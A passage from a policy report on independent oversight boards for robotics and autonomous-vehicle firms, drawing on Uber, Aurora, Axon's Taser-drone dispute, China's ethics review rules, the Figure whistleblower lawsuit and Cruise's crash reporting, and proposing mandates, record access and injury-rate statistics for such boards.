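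Uber also said that it would not release the board's findings and recommendations, according to Gardner Business Media, and none appear to have become public since. This makes it almost impossible to judge whether the board did any good. Uber made many changes after the crash. It put two operators in every test car, limited each operator to four hours of driving a day, installed cameras that detect a distracted operator, and introduced a more formal process for approving road tests. The board was not responsible for all of these changes, since Uber had already described its system for monitoring drivers in June 2018, more than a year before it announced the board.

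In August 2020 Uber still cited the board as evidence of its commitment to safety in an updated safety report to NHTSA, which companies file voluntarily. TTNews' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* reports that safety advocates had compared such reports to marketing brochures. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety said that a regulator focused on consumers would have made them compulsory long before. The same criticism applies to a board when the public knows it exists but can't see its objections.

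The driverless-truck and car developer Aurora acquired Uber's self-driving division in January 2021. It is unclear exactly when Uber's board stopped work, but the sale came before its first members could have served two years. In June 2021 Aurora announced its own safety advisory board, made up of all six members of Uber's board and Karen Rasmussen of the Independent Carrier Safety Association. Nat Beuse, who had been head of safety at Uber's division and now held the equivalent job at Aurora, announced the board in *Our updated Safety Report and first-ever Safety Advisory Board* (Beuse, 2021). Beuse wrote that the members would offer an outside view of Aurora's approach and feedback on how it manages risk.

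Keeping the members was sensible because they already knew some of the technology and staff. But if Aurora had not wanted an outside board, the group's work could have ended with the sale, even though many of the same engineers were still developing driverless vehicles.

### Ethics committees in China

China requires some companies to have an ethics committee. The rule is in the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued in 2023 and which took effect that December. Under Article 4, organisations, including companies, universities and hospitals, must set up an ethics review committee if they work in a field such as medicine or AI and their research touches on ethically sensitive areas.

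A committee needs at least seven members, including experts in the relevant technology and in ethics and law, as well as people from outside the organisation. The organisation must provide staff and money and protect the committee's independence. The committee can approve a project, require changes or reject it, so it formally has more power than Uber's board had.

The measures have no separate category for robots. An annex lists kinds of research that need a second review, and two of them could apply. One is developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health. A humanoid that chooses its own movements beside factory workers would probably qualify. The other is developing systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. This might cover a companion robot, but "integration" could also mean something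 closer to a brain implant.

For research on the list, the company's committee carries out the first review. The company then asks a local authority or the ministry responsible for its industry to arrange a second review by a panel of at least five experts, none of whom can be members of the company's committee. The second review is a useful safeguard because the company chooses its committee but not the panel. It works only if the company recognises that its project is on the list.

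Like the European Parliament's code, the measures concern research and development, and give a committee no clear role once the robots are on sale. Organisations must register their committees on a national platform and file annual reports there, so officials may know much more about the committees' work than the public does. It is not yet established whether Unitree and UBTech have such committees, or what any such committees have decided.

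More specific rules are being developed. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft measures on ethics review for AI. In February 2026 it issued a system of standards for humanoids, with safety and ethics as one of six parts. Under this system, a robot that loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation should enter a safe state, for example by freezing or slowly lowering its arms. A two-legged robot must keep its balance while it does this. The system also gives guidance on when a robot may decide for itself and when a human must step in, according to Robotics and Automation News. A company's ethics committee could use this guidance to check a design.

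The ministry committee that wrote the system has more than 120 members, many from robot makers. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, is a deputy director according to the same account, though Fiorillo calls him a co-chair. His seat gives Unitree influence over the industry's rules, but it does not mean that anyone independent reviews Unitree's own launches.

UBTech's companion robots would be a good test for an ethics committee. The company unveiled its lifelike U1 series on 30 June 2026 and soon had more than 13,000 advance orders, over ten times its sales of full-size humanoids in 2025. The robots run an AI model meant to recognise more than 20 emotions. Days after the launch, two Chinese industry bodies issued an initiative to guide the development of such robots. UBTech says its robots are for emotional companionship and are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners", according to China Daily's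 *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026).

Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026) reports that the company also restricts the robots to adult buyers and users. A shop can check a buyer's age, but it cannot stop a child from talking to the robot at home. A committee could have asked, before the first deliveries due in September, how the robot would recognise a child and respond.

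## What a board is asked to review

A board's mandate determines what it reviews. At UBTech, for example, the mandate would determine whether a committee asks how a companion robot recognises a child. A firm that writes a mandate chooses whether reviews cover safety, security or the ethics of how people use the robot. It also chooses whether they examine a component, a whole product or a customer's use of the product, and when they take place, for example when engineers start a design, before a pilot, a release, an announcement or a software update, or after an incident.

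A decision reaches the board only if the mandate covers the issue it raises, the activity it concerns and the time at which it is made. Suppose a board reviews the safety of every new product before release, and approves a patrol robot for shopping centres. The robot also records shoppers' conversations, but the board doesn't consider this because privacy is a matter of ethics, not safety. A school then buys the robot to patrol its playground, and the board doesn't hear of it because it reviews products, not customers' uses. A month later an update doubles the robot's top speed, and the board doesn't review it because the robot has already been released. Adding ethics and security to the mandate would bring the recordings under review, but not the school's use or the update.

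Axon's AI Ethics Board published an unusual amount about its work, which makes it possible to trace how a decision got past it.

### Axon's board and its mandate

Axon, which sells Tasers, body cameras and software to police forces, set up its AI Ethics Board in April 2018 with outside experts in fields such as computer science, law, civil liberties and policing. According to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the members' job was to advise Axon on AI-powered police technology, and they did not formally approve products. At their first meeting, they established operating principles that were the closest thing the board had to a mandate. The principles were written as promises from Axon to the board.

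Under the main principle, Axon would give the board a chance to discuss any new AI application or police technology that the company was considering and that might carry substantial ethical risks. It would also discuss new products with the board before launching any that raised ethical concerns. Other principles committed Axon to explaining its algorithms, training data and data security to the members. The board's review therefore covered mostly ethics, with some security.

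The members of Axon's board soon found that they had neither the time nor the expertise to vet every product or update. They concentrated on AI products still in development, and received only a short briefing on a new Taser. In an open letter in April 2018, civil rights groups including the ACLU and the NAACP had asked the board to examine all of Axon's digital products. They had also asked it to find ways of limiting what customers did with them, such as contracts that let Axon withdraw a product from a police force that misused it. Axon at first said it could not dictate its customers' policies or patrol misuse. The members kept disputing this, because Axon already controlled some aspects of how police used its products.

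The full board met twice a year, usually for two days. Members signed agreements not to disclose unreleased products, but could discuss a product once Axon had made it public. Employees could take ethical concerns to one of the members in confidence. In 2019 the members wrote that Axon had never failed to give them information they asked for, though in one case they had learned of a product only shortly before the meeting about it. They wanted to hear about products before Axon began designing them, because later changes can cost too much. They acknowledged that much of the information in such early reviews was speculative.

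They also wrote a list of questions for judging a proposed use of a technology. One is whether people could use the technology in ways other than those under discussion. Another is about "mission creep", whether gradual or after a critical event.

For several years Axon often took the board's advice. In 2019 it agreed not to develop face-matching products, including for its body cameras, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report* adds that Axon adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations on a licence-plate reader. Axon also dropped a feature that would have let the public send social media posts to the police as evidence. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff, and its director, Barry Friedman, was a board member, so it had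 reasons to present the board as effective. The face-matching decision may also have required little change at Axon, which had told the members that none of its staff were building such a product. The social media feature is better evidence of the board's influence, because Axon had been working on it.

### A year on one police use

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or a ground robot and fire remotely. The board reviewed it for more than a year. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the review. The nine board members who later resigned wrote it with the Policing Project's staff.

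With Axon's agreement, the board considered only one use of a drone carrying a Taser, as an alternative to shooting an armed person. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun, which works from further away. A drone could bring the Taser within range while the officers kept their distance. The members thought this was the most persuasive use because it might save lives. Several thought other uses, such as controlling protests or patrolling the border, were inappropriate from the start.

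The board then designed the best pilot it could. A human would have to decide on every shot, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the rules. Most members wanted legislators to authorise the drones before a police force used them. Axon would publish information and video about each incident, and would disable the weapon if a customer misused it. Police forces would have to prohibit every use that their policy did not expressly permit.

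Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce violence by police. Only three studies could support conclusions about cause and effect, and their results conflicted. In Chicago, police used force 10% more often overall after getting Tasers and did not use guns less, although their use of force declined after Axon changed its training materials. In a British study, officers used force 23% more often on shifts that included someone with a Taser, but the researchers had not assigned the Tasers at random. In a Las Vegas training exercise, officers used Tasers in place of heavier force, but they faced no danger.

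In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even assuming Axon would adopt all the safeguards. The four in favour thought the safeguards were good enough for a few cities, given that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The majority doubted that police would obey the rules. There are about 18,000 police agencies in the United States, and many officers dismissed by one find work at another. If the pilot succeeded, Axon might sell the drones to forces much worse than those in the trial.

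The majority's main worry was what the customers would do with the drone. A review of the drone as a product would probably have missed this objection, because an accurate, well-secured drone could have passed.

### Drones for schools

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. The following Tuesday an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company was going ahead with Taser drones and would present them as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Friedman called an emergency meeting and repeatedly urged Axon to wait.

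On 2 June, Axon (2022) announced that it had "formally begun development" of a remotely operated Taser drone, which it said could stop a mass shooter within 60 seconds. It expected a proof of concept in 2023 and a finished system in 2024. Axon disclosed in the press release that most of the board had advised against police use of such drones, and said it had asked the board to "re-engage" after the shootings.

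The new plan differed from the one the board had rejected. Axon executives suggested mounting the drones in school ceilings and giving drone operators access to the school's cameras. The board had briefly discussed use in schools but never evaluated it or proposed safeguards for it. Friedman and colleagues point out that mass shooters often wear body armour, which can make a Taser useless, and that a drone cannot get through a closed door. They also feared that schools would use the cameras to punish pupils for minor misbehaviour.

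The board issued a unanimous statement calling the announcement "deeply regrettable", and Axon posted the statement on Twitter. Nine members resigned on 6 June, including Ryan Calo, who had proposed the federal robotics commission. The chief executive, Rick Smith, responded by pausing the project. The board disbanded soon afterwards.

Sources disagree about how many members Axon's ethics board had. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) gives 13, and Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) repeats the figure. The later report by the nine former members gives 12 several times, including in its account of the vote. That figure is almost certainly right, because the former members knew their own colleagues and the eight-to-four vote adds up to 12. Schuett and colleagues'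 figure of 11 matches the list of members in the board's 2019 report, and Axon must have added one after that.

### Axon's account and the members'

Smith said he went public to start a discussion while people were paying attention. He feared that if he waited six months, they would forget the pain of Uvalde and think mostly about what could go wrong, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He denied ignoring the board and said people could debate and disagree. After the resignations, he called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and said the delivery date only showed what was possible. He regretted that the board members had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

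He also defended the board's lack of power. According to Protocol, he argued that Axon, which makes tools for police, had deliberately chosen members sceptical of the police. If they could overrule the company, he said, he would have to add members more favourable to the police, which would defeat the board's purpose. He noted that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone proposal.

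In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members acknowledge that they were only advisers and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They objected that Axon had bypassed its promise to consult them. Friedman also questioned the hurry, since the drones were a couple of years away on Axon's own schedule.

The members have the stronger case on consultation. They had spent more than a year reviewing a much narrower plan, but got only two days' notice of a finished decision on this one, which left them no time to evaluate it. Smith described the drone as only an idea, which is hard to reconcile with a press release that announced formal development and gave delivery dates. But he was open about the board's opposition, and the members' resignations probably helped to stop the project, at least temporarily. An advisory board can therefore influence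 a firm through publicity even after the firm has bypassed it, though in this case members gave up their seats to do so.

### Whether the mandate covered schools

Axon had promised to let the board discuss the pros and cons of AI applications with substantial ethical risks while the company was considering them. On the most natural reading, that promise covered a Taser drone with software to help aim it. Friedman told The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, that the operating principles required Axon to consult the board before going public with the drone.

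But the wording of the principles, at least in 2019, gave Axon some room to argue. They covered new technologies and products, and the board had already discussed a Taser drone at length, so Axon could have claimed that putting the same weapon in a school was a new use of an old proposal. The principles also required a discussion before a launch but didn't mention announcements, and Smith insisted that Axon had launched nothing. They gave the board an "opportunity" to discuss a technology without specifying how long it would have or what documents it would receive.

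The board's decision to study only one use added to the problem. It was a sensible way to begin, because if the most persuasive use fails, weaker ones probably should too. But it left the board with no findings or safeguards for schools when Axon proposed using the product there. The safeguards the board drew up for the pilot would have limited police forces to expressly permitted uses, but Axon had made no similar promise to the board about its own plans.

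A better clause might require the company to consult the board before it develops, announces or sells a product for a use, place or group of people that the board has not reviewed, and to supply the relevant documents at least 30 days beforehand. This would have covered the school drones in three ways, since schools were a new place, children were a new group, and Axon was about to announce development. If the 30 days had started with the email to Friedman, Axon could have made its announcement at the end of June. A four-week delay would have mattered little for a product due in 2024, and it is much shorter than the six months Smith feared.

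A board has reason to review announcements, even though they injure nobody directly, because they create expectations among customers and investors that make a plan harder to abandon. Axon's share price rose on the news of the drones. But a firm should be able to discuss ideas in public without permission, and Smith had already described a similar drone in his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*. The clause could exempt such discussion by applying only when the firm says it has begun development, gives a delivery date or takes orders.

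### Review at Axon since 2022

In September 2022 Axon announced a successor, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon's slides from that autumn list 16 members in the United States and Britain, including academics and community leaders. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* says the council comments on a limited number of early-stage products each year, not the full product line.

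This mandate is narrower than the old board's. It doesn't clearly include later changes to a product, and if Axon's managers choose which products the council sees, they can leave out the most controversial. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. In 2023, The Markup found neither reports by the council nor its operating principles on Axon's website. Axon has since offered a report on the council's work in 2023, and a broader Axon report for 2024 covers both the council and the company's own community team. In 2024 Axon also introduced a Responsible Innovation Framework for developing products, and Axon (2025) describes the council as central to this work.

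Axon kept considering armed drones after the pause. In April 2023 it said it saw longer-term opportunities for "less-lethal robotic payloads", though the work was at an early stage. A foundation that promotes non-violence asked Axon's shareholders to vote to end the project. Axon replied that police could probably have used an armed drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had analysed, but it did not share the analysis with the news site The Markup. In September 2023 it told the site that it was still exploring the concept and had nothing for sale.

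Meanwhile, Axon's business in other drones grew. In July 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can distract people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. In June 2024 Axon and Skydio, an American drone maker whose products Axon had offered to police since 2021, launched a service that sends drones to emergency calls, often before officers arrive (Axon and Skydio, 2024). In November 2026 Axon said it would invest a further $1.2 billion in Skydio, which would raise its stake to about 37% (CNA's *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio*, 2026). Axon would also become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada (Police1's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*).

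Neither company's announcements of these deals describe a drone carrying a Taser. Axon said in October 2026 that the council provides "ongoing input and feedback" (Axon (2026)), but it is not known whether the council has reviewed any of the drones. Its mandate fits them badly because Sky-Hero's machines were already on the market when Axon bought the company, and Skydio designs its own, so neither company's drones would necessarily count as early-stage Axon products. A robotics firm that buys or resells other companies' machines needs a board whose mandate covers those machines too.

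### When a warehouse robot goes home

A robot's use can also change without a major announcement. For example, a board might approve a humanoid for moving boxes in warehouses, where the floors are flat and everyone nearby is a trained adult. A year later, engineers might release an update that lets the robot load dishwashers and carry drinks, and the sales department might then offer it to households. This is plausible because Figure has already designed a humanoid for both homes and workplaces.

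Neither department may think that it needs the board. The engineers have changed no hardware, and the update works well in the warehouse. The sales staff are selling a robot that the board has approved. But the approval rested on assumptions about the building and the people in it, and these no longer hold. A mandate could list the changes that send the robot back to the board:

| Change | In this example | What the board should ask for |
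|---|---|---|
| Place | Homes have stairs, rugs and pets | Tests of falls and obstacles in furnished rooms |
| People nearby | Children, visitors and frail people replace trained workers | Tests of how the robot responds to a crawling child |
| Task | The robot carries hot drinks and handles knives | A safety case for each dangerous task, or a list of tasks that the robot refuses |
| Software | The update changes how the robot moves or detects people | Test results from the new version |
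| Data and control | Cameras and perhaps remote operators enter bedrooms | Rules on who can see the images or steer the robot |
| Public commitment | The firm takes orders and promises a delivery date | A list of the tests that are still unfinished |
| Incident | The robot nearly drops a pan on someone during a home trial | The robot's logs and a decision on whether to continue the trial |

The firm would probably decide to enter the home market long before it finished the update. The best time for a first review is when it makes that decision, because the engineers can still change the design if the board thinks the robot needs weaker motors or a softer shell. The board cannot yet judge how well the robot behaves around children, so it would need a second review before a trial in real homes and another before general sale. After the launch, incidents and important updates would prompt further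 reviews.

The original approval should also state its limits. If the board had approved the robot "for moving boxes in warehouses closed to the public, with the software tested in March", the sales department could not treat that approval as permission to sell it to families. Any use outside those limits would need a new review by default. Axon's board included the same rule for police forces in its design for the ION pilot.

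Customers may change how they use a robot without telling the firm. A warehouse owner could take one home, or sell it to someone with small children. The board cannot review a change the firm doesn't know about, but it can ask beforehand how the firm would find out and what it could do. For instance, the firm might block household tasks until it has registered the robot for home use. But the firm would then need to know where its robots are, which raises privacy questions in a home.

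### How much a part-time board can handle

A mandate this broad could easily overwhelm the board. Axon's board met only twice a year, needed more than a year to consider one use of one weapon, and conceded early on that it could not examine every update. Axon kept its promises to disclose information so thoroughly that its presentations took up much of the early meetings and left little time for discussion. It later sent briefings and short videos in advance. A robotics firm may update its software far more often than a board can meet, and members who skim dozens of reports could miss an important one.

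A board's mandate can cover every decision, but usually only the riskiest go to a full meeting. Suppose a firm makes 100 changes a year. Perhaps 80 of them, such as a new battery display, don't affect how the robot moves or whom it meets, and staff could simply record these. Two or three board members could review another 15 between meetings. The full board could review the remaining five, including any move into homes, at quarterly meetings.

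Somebody has to sort the changes, however, and managers who want to launch a product have a reason to call it low-risk. Axon's main principle had this weakness, because it applied only to technologies with "substantial" ethical risks and did not specify who would decide what was substantial. It is safer to sort changes by facts that are hard to dispute, such as whether a robot will work near children, carry a weapon or exert more force than before. These questions take much less judgement than whether the robot is ethically risky. The school drones would have gone to the full board under any sensible list of this kind.

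Such a list would be worse at catching small changes with unexpected effects. An update that improves the robot's grip might also slow down its detection of people, and the engineers could honestly record it as minor. The board should therefore receive the complete list of changes, including any the staff consider harmless, and have the right to review any of them. It could also pick a few at random for a closer look. This would take members much less time than reviewing everything, and it would give the staff a reason to sort the changes carefully.

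## What a board is able to see

A complete list of changes helps a board only if its members can find out the details of each change. An engineer might record an update as "faster arm movement", which is accurate but omits how hard the arm now hits. To judge the update, members would need the test results, and perhaps a conversation with whoever ran the tests.

### The records a board needs

Seven kinds of record would cover most of what a board has to judge in a robotics firm:

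| Record | What it can show | What members should check |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analyses | The ways engineers think the robot could hurt someone | Whether they considered children, visitors and people who fall |
| Force and stopping tests | How hard the robot can hit, and how far it moves after an order to stop | The speed, load and software version in the test |
| Injury and near-miss logs | What has already gone wrong | How many hours the robots ran near people, and who can add an entry |
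| Software changes | Which version each robot ran on a given day | Whether anyone repeated the safety tests after the change |
| Remote-operation records | When a person was steering the robot, and from where | How often operators stepped in to prevent an accident |
| Security tests | How testers got into the robot's systems | Which weaknesses are still open, and for how long |
| Staff complaints | Concerns that managers rejected or never answered | What happened to the complaint and to the employee |

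The records are most useful together. For example, members need the list of software changes to know whether a force test is still current. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Figure sends its robots new software every week.

Remote-operation records let a board check whether people were controlling a robot, which outsiders can only argue about. In May 2026, Figure streamed live video of its robots sorting parcels, and some viewers suspected that people were steering them. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, insisted that the robots worked autonomously, according to CzechCrunch's *Rozjel už čtyři miliardové firmy*. The difference matters for safety because hours under human control are weak evidence of how a robot behaves on its own.

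### Four kinds of access

In a briefing, managers choose what to present to the board. This kind of access is the easiest to arrange, and it is often useful because engineers can explain in an hour what members might not work out from the files in a week. But members have no way of knowing what the managers left out.

A right to request lets the board name a document and obliges the firm to supply it by a deadline. Members can then compare a summary with the test report behind it, but only if they know or guess that the report exists.

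If a board has the right to inspect, its members or experts they choose can visit the laboratory, search the incident database, and watch a test or have someone repeat it. They may find things that nobody thought to mention. Inspection takes much more time than reading, and members who don't know the technology may look in the wrong place.

A direct line from staff lets employees contact the board without going through their managers, and lets board members speak to employees alone. Axon had a simple version of this, a confidential contact for employees. A direct line works only if employees know about it and trust it. Even then, a complaint gives the board only one side of a dispute.

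A direct line from staff to the board matters most when a concern would otherwise have to pass through the manager it is about. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, alleges in a lawsuit filed in June 2026 that his supervisor fired him just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Kim's complaint concerns a chatbot, but a supervisor at a robotics firm could just as easily stop an employee from presenting safety concerns to its leaders.

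An oversight board has no power to subpoena documents, so its charter should specify what happens when managers refuse to provide them. For example, managers might have ten days to supply a document or explain their refusal in writing, with a copy to the company's directors. Without such a clause, managers can delay until the product has shipped.

### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the head of Figure's safety center, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in federal court in the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots were dangerous. Figure denies this, and the account that follows is his.

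Gruendel formally started work on 7 October 2024. He alleges that in his first week he found Figure had no formal safety procedures, no incident reporting system and no process for assessing the risks of its robots. The only other person responsible for worker safety, he alleges, was a contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. He also alleges that Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved a safety roadmap but told him they disliked written product requirements. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* gives these details from the complaint.

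In early 2025 Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel wrote a second roadmap and called a meeting about it, which he says Adcock did not attend. Figure also had him prepare a safety roadmap for two prospective investors. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel warned executives not to downgrade this roadmap afterwards, and that he claims they "gutted" it the same month a large investment round closed. He told them this could be interpreted as fraudulent.

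In July 2025 Gruendel ran impact tests on the Figure 02 robot. The complaint alleges that the robot moved at superhuman speed and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The next day Figure gave him a raise of $10,000 a year and praised his work. He wrote to Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, and says he got no answer. He then told Edelberg that Figure had to move staff away from the robots immediately.

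The complaint also describes near misses. A malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. Another came within two feet of kicking someone in the head, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post on the lawsuit. Gruendel alleges that Figure largely abandoned work on an emergency stop for staff working near the robots, and that it removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

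Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025. He says the company cited a change in business direction, but a spokesperson later told CNBC that Figure had fired him for poor performance and would disprove his "falsehoods" in court. A raise and a good review five weeks earlier are hard to reconcile with poor performance. But the public knows about the review from his own complaint, and Figure may have other evidence about his work.

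The lawsuit may never establish how dangerous the robot was. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, explains that one of the California laws involved protects employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation. Another presumes retaliation if the employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, unless the employer rebuts that presumption. Gruendel could therefore win without proving that the robot could fracture a skull, and Figure could win by showing it had another reason to dismiss him. In 2026 CzechCrunch reported that the company still rejected the accusations. No ruling or settlement appears to be public.

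### What a board at Figure would have learned

Suppose the allegations are accurate and Figure had an oversight board in 2025. If the board had received only briefings, its members would probably have seen the same roadmap as the investors and been equally pleased with it. Managers would have had little reason to tell the board later that they had weakened the roadmap. The investors had more power than most boards, since they could refuse to pay, and Gruendel still thought the change could mislead them.

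Public statements would not have helped either. On 30 June 2025 Gruendel himself wrote on LinkedIn that Figure's approach to safety "consistently prioritizes the highest risks". He was presenting the company's battery, and employees rarely criticise their employer in public.

A right to request documents would have let the members see the July test results, if they had thought to ask for force tests, and compare the roadmap before and after the investment. If they had asked for the near-miss log, they would have learned that there wasn't one, an important finding about a company that had promised to publish a list of failures every quarter. But a right to documents is of little use if managers avoid writing things down, so a board's charter should require the firm to keep certain records as well as share them.

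An inspection would probably have revealed more. Members who walked through the laboratory could have seen employees standing close to the robots without barriers and asked where the emergency stop was. They might even have noticed the refrigerator door and asked how it got there, which requires no background in robotics.

A direct line to the board would have been the quickest. With it, Gruendel could have sent the board his test data in July, more than a month before his dismissal. Instead, by his own account, he kept sending warnings to the two executives who had ignored earlier ones, while his regular safety meetings with Adcock went from weekly to quarterly.

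The board would then have had to check Gruendel's claims, but not to judge how well he did his job. It could have asked an outside laboratory to repeat the impact test. Members would have needed to know which part of the body the test represented and how large the contact area was, because a force that bruises a thigh can break a cheekbone. They should also have asked whether the robot could reach the test speed in ordinary work. If the laboratory confirmed the result, Figure would have had to slow the robot down or keep people away from it, whatever the reason for his dismissal.

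These questions have become more pressing since he left. Figure has tried its robots in 30 homes around San Francisco, and CzechCrunch reports that they completed their tasks on the first attempt 56% of the time. A board would want to know what happened in the other 44%, since an unfolded towel and a fall beside a child would both count as failures.

### How Cruise described a crash

Managers can also show all the evidence and still give an incomplete picture. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

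Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told the authorities, and published the firm's report in January 2024. Cruise staff had met officials the day after the crash, when more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. In several meetings, the staff played or tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The staff did not mention the dragging. They had decided to rely on the video to show it, and were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

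Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise paid the firm, so the finding on intent should be treated with caution, but the report was critical enough that it can hardly have been written to please the client.

The penalties followed over the next year:

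- California's public utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024.
- NHTSA announced a settlement of $1.5 million in September 2024 over the incomplete crash reports.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

These penalties add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing permission to operate was far more serious. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, officials said, the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, although it gave the cost and growing competition as its reasons.

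An oversight board that got the same briefing as the officials could have missed the dragging too. If board members had a right to inspect, one could have watched the full video on a Cruise computer and compared it with the draft report to NHTSA. Any of the 100 employees could also have raised the omission if they had a direct line to the board. The first meetings with officials took place within a day, too soon for a board that meets quarterly. But companies had to update their crash reports after ten days, so one member on call could have caught the omission before the update went out.

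A useful rule would require the firm to send the board its raw data on any serious accident, along with its first report to a regulator, when it files that report. The board would then check one document against one recording, which is much less work than investigating the accident.

### A million hours without an injury

Managers may also be too reassured by accurate figures. Suppose a firm's 500 robots each ran for 2,000 hours last year, a million hours in total, and nobody reported an injury. The true injury rate could still be well above zero, because the firm may have been lucky.

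If injuries happen at random at an average rate of *r* per million hours, the probability of a million hours without one is *e*<sup>−*r*</sup>. At a rate of 1, this is about 37%, so a million hours without an injury would not be unusual. At a rate of 3, it is 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3 injuries per million hours the 95% upper bound after a million hours without an injury, because any higher rate would have made that record less than 5% likely.

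This calculation assumes that people report every injury. If they report only half, reported injuries occur at a rate of *r*/2, and the probability of seeing none is *e*<sup>−*r*/2</sup>. That falls to 5% when *r* is 6, so the upper bound doubles to about 6 injuries per million hours.

The bound is the highest rate that the data do not rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. But the bound becomes important when a fleet grows. According to Thubron, Figure forecasts more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029. If each ran 2,000 hours a year, a rate of 3 injuries per million hours would mean 1,200 injuries a year, and a rate of 6 would mean 2,400. The clean year with 500 robots could not rule out either outcome.

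The calculation also assumes that injuries are independent and that the rate was the same for all robots and throughout the year. Weekly software updates make a constant rate doubtful. At 40 hours a week each, 500 robots run for only 20,000 hours on each version, and a week without injuries gives an upper bound of 150 injuries per million hours for that version. Earlier weeks are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it behaves like the old ones.

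The hours also count only if people were near the robots. If people were nearby a tenth of the time, the firm has 100,000 relevant hours, and the upper bound is 30 injuries per million of those hours. Early trials involve even fewer hours. Sacra puts the Figure 02's work at a BMW plant at a little over 1,250 hours. Even if nobody was hurt, the upper bound would be about 2,400 injuries per million hours, or roughly one every 400 hours.

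Nobody knows what share of injuries robotics firms record, so the figure of half is an assumption. A clean public record can be misleading. According to The Spokesman-Review, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported workplace injuries at SpaceX in 2023, including amputations and a death. SpaceX has defended its safety record.

The board would learn more from near misses than from injuries because near misses are more common. Suppose the same fleet had 20 near misses in the six months before an update and 40 in the six months after it, over equal numbers of hours. If the update had made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The injury log would be empty for both periods, but the near misses would give the board a good reason to look at the update before anyone was hurt.

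A board cannot convert near misses directly into injuries, because nobody knows how many robots hit a refrigerator for each one that hits a person. The increase could also have a harmless cause, such as a new manager encouraging staff to report more. A board should avoid punishing a firm for a rising count, because staff would soon learn to report less. It can check whether staff are reporting more by comparing their reports with the robots' own data. If the robots recorded 40 hard collisions and staff reported 20 of them, the board would know that staff reported half of the collisions, though they might report injuries more reliably.

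### Trade secrets

Robotics firms have reason to worry about leaks, but a board of six adds little risk when hundreds of employees already have access to a firm's designs. In June 2025 Tesla sued a former engineer on its humanoid robot, Optimus, and the company Proception, claiming that the engineer had misappropriated trade secrets to profit from Tesla's investments (Fortune, 2025). That claim concerns a person who had worked on the robot every day, though a board member who also advised a rival could do similar damage.

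Members can sign confidentiality terms and agree not to work for competitors for a year or two. The work restriction makes recruitment harder, since many people who understand humanoids work for a robot maker or hope to. The confidentiality terms limit what the board can tell the public. They should at least allow members to report a serious danger to a regulator, and to announce that they objected to a product without revealing how it works. Otherwise the firm could use the terms to silence members who criticize it.

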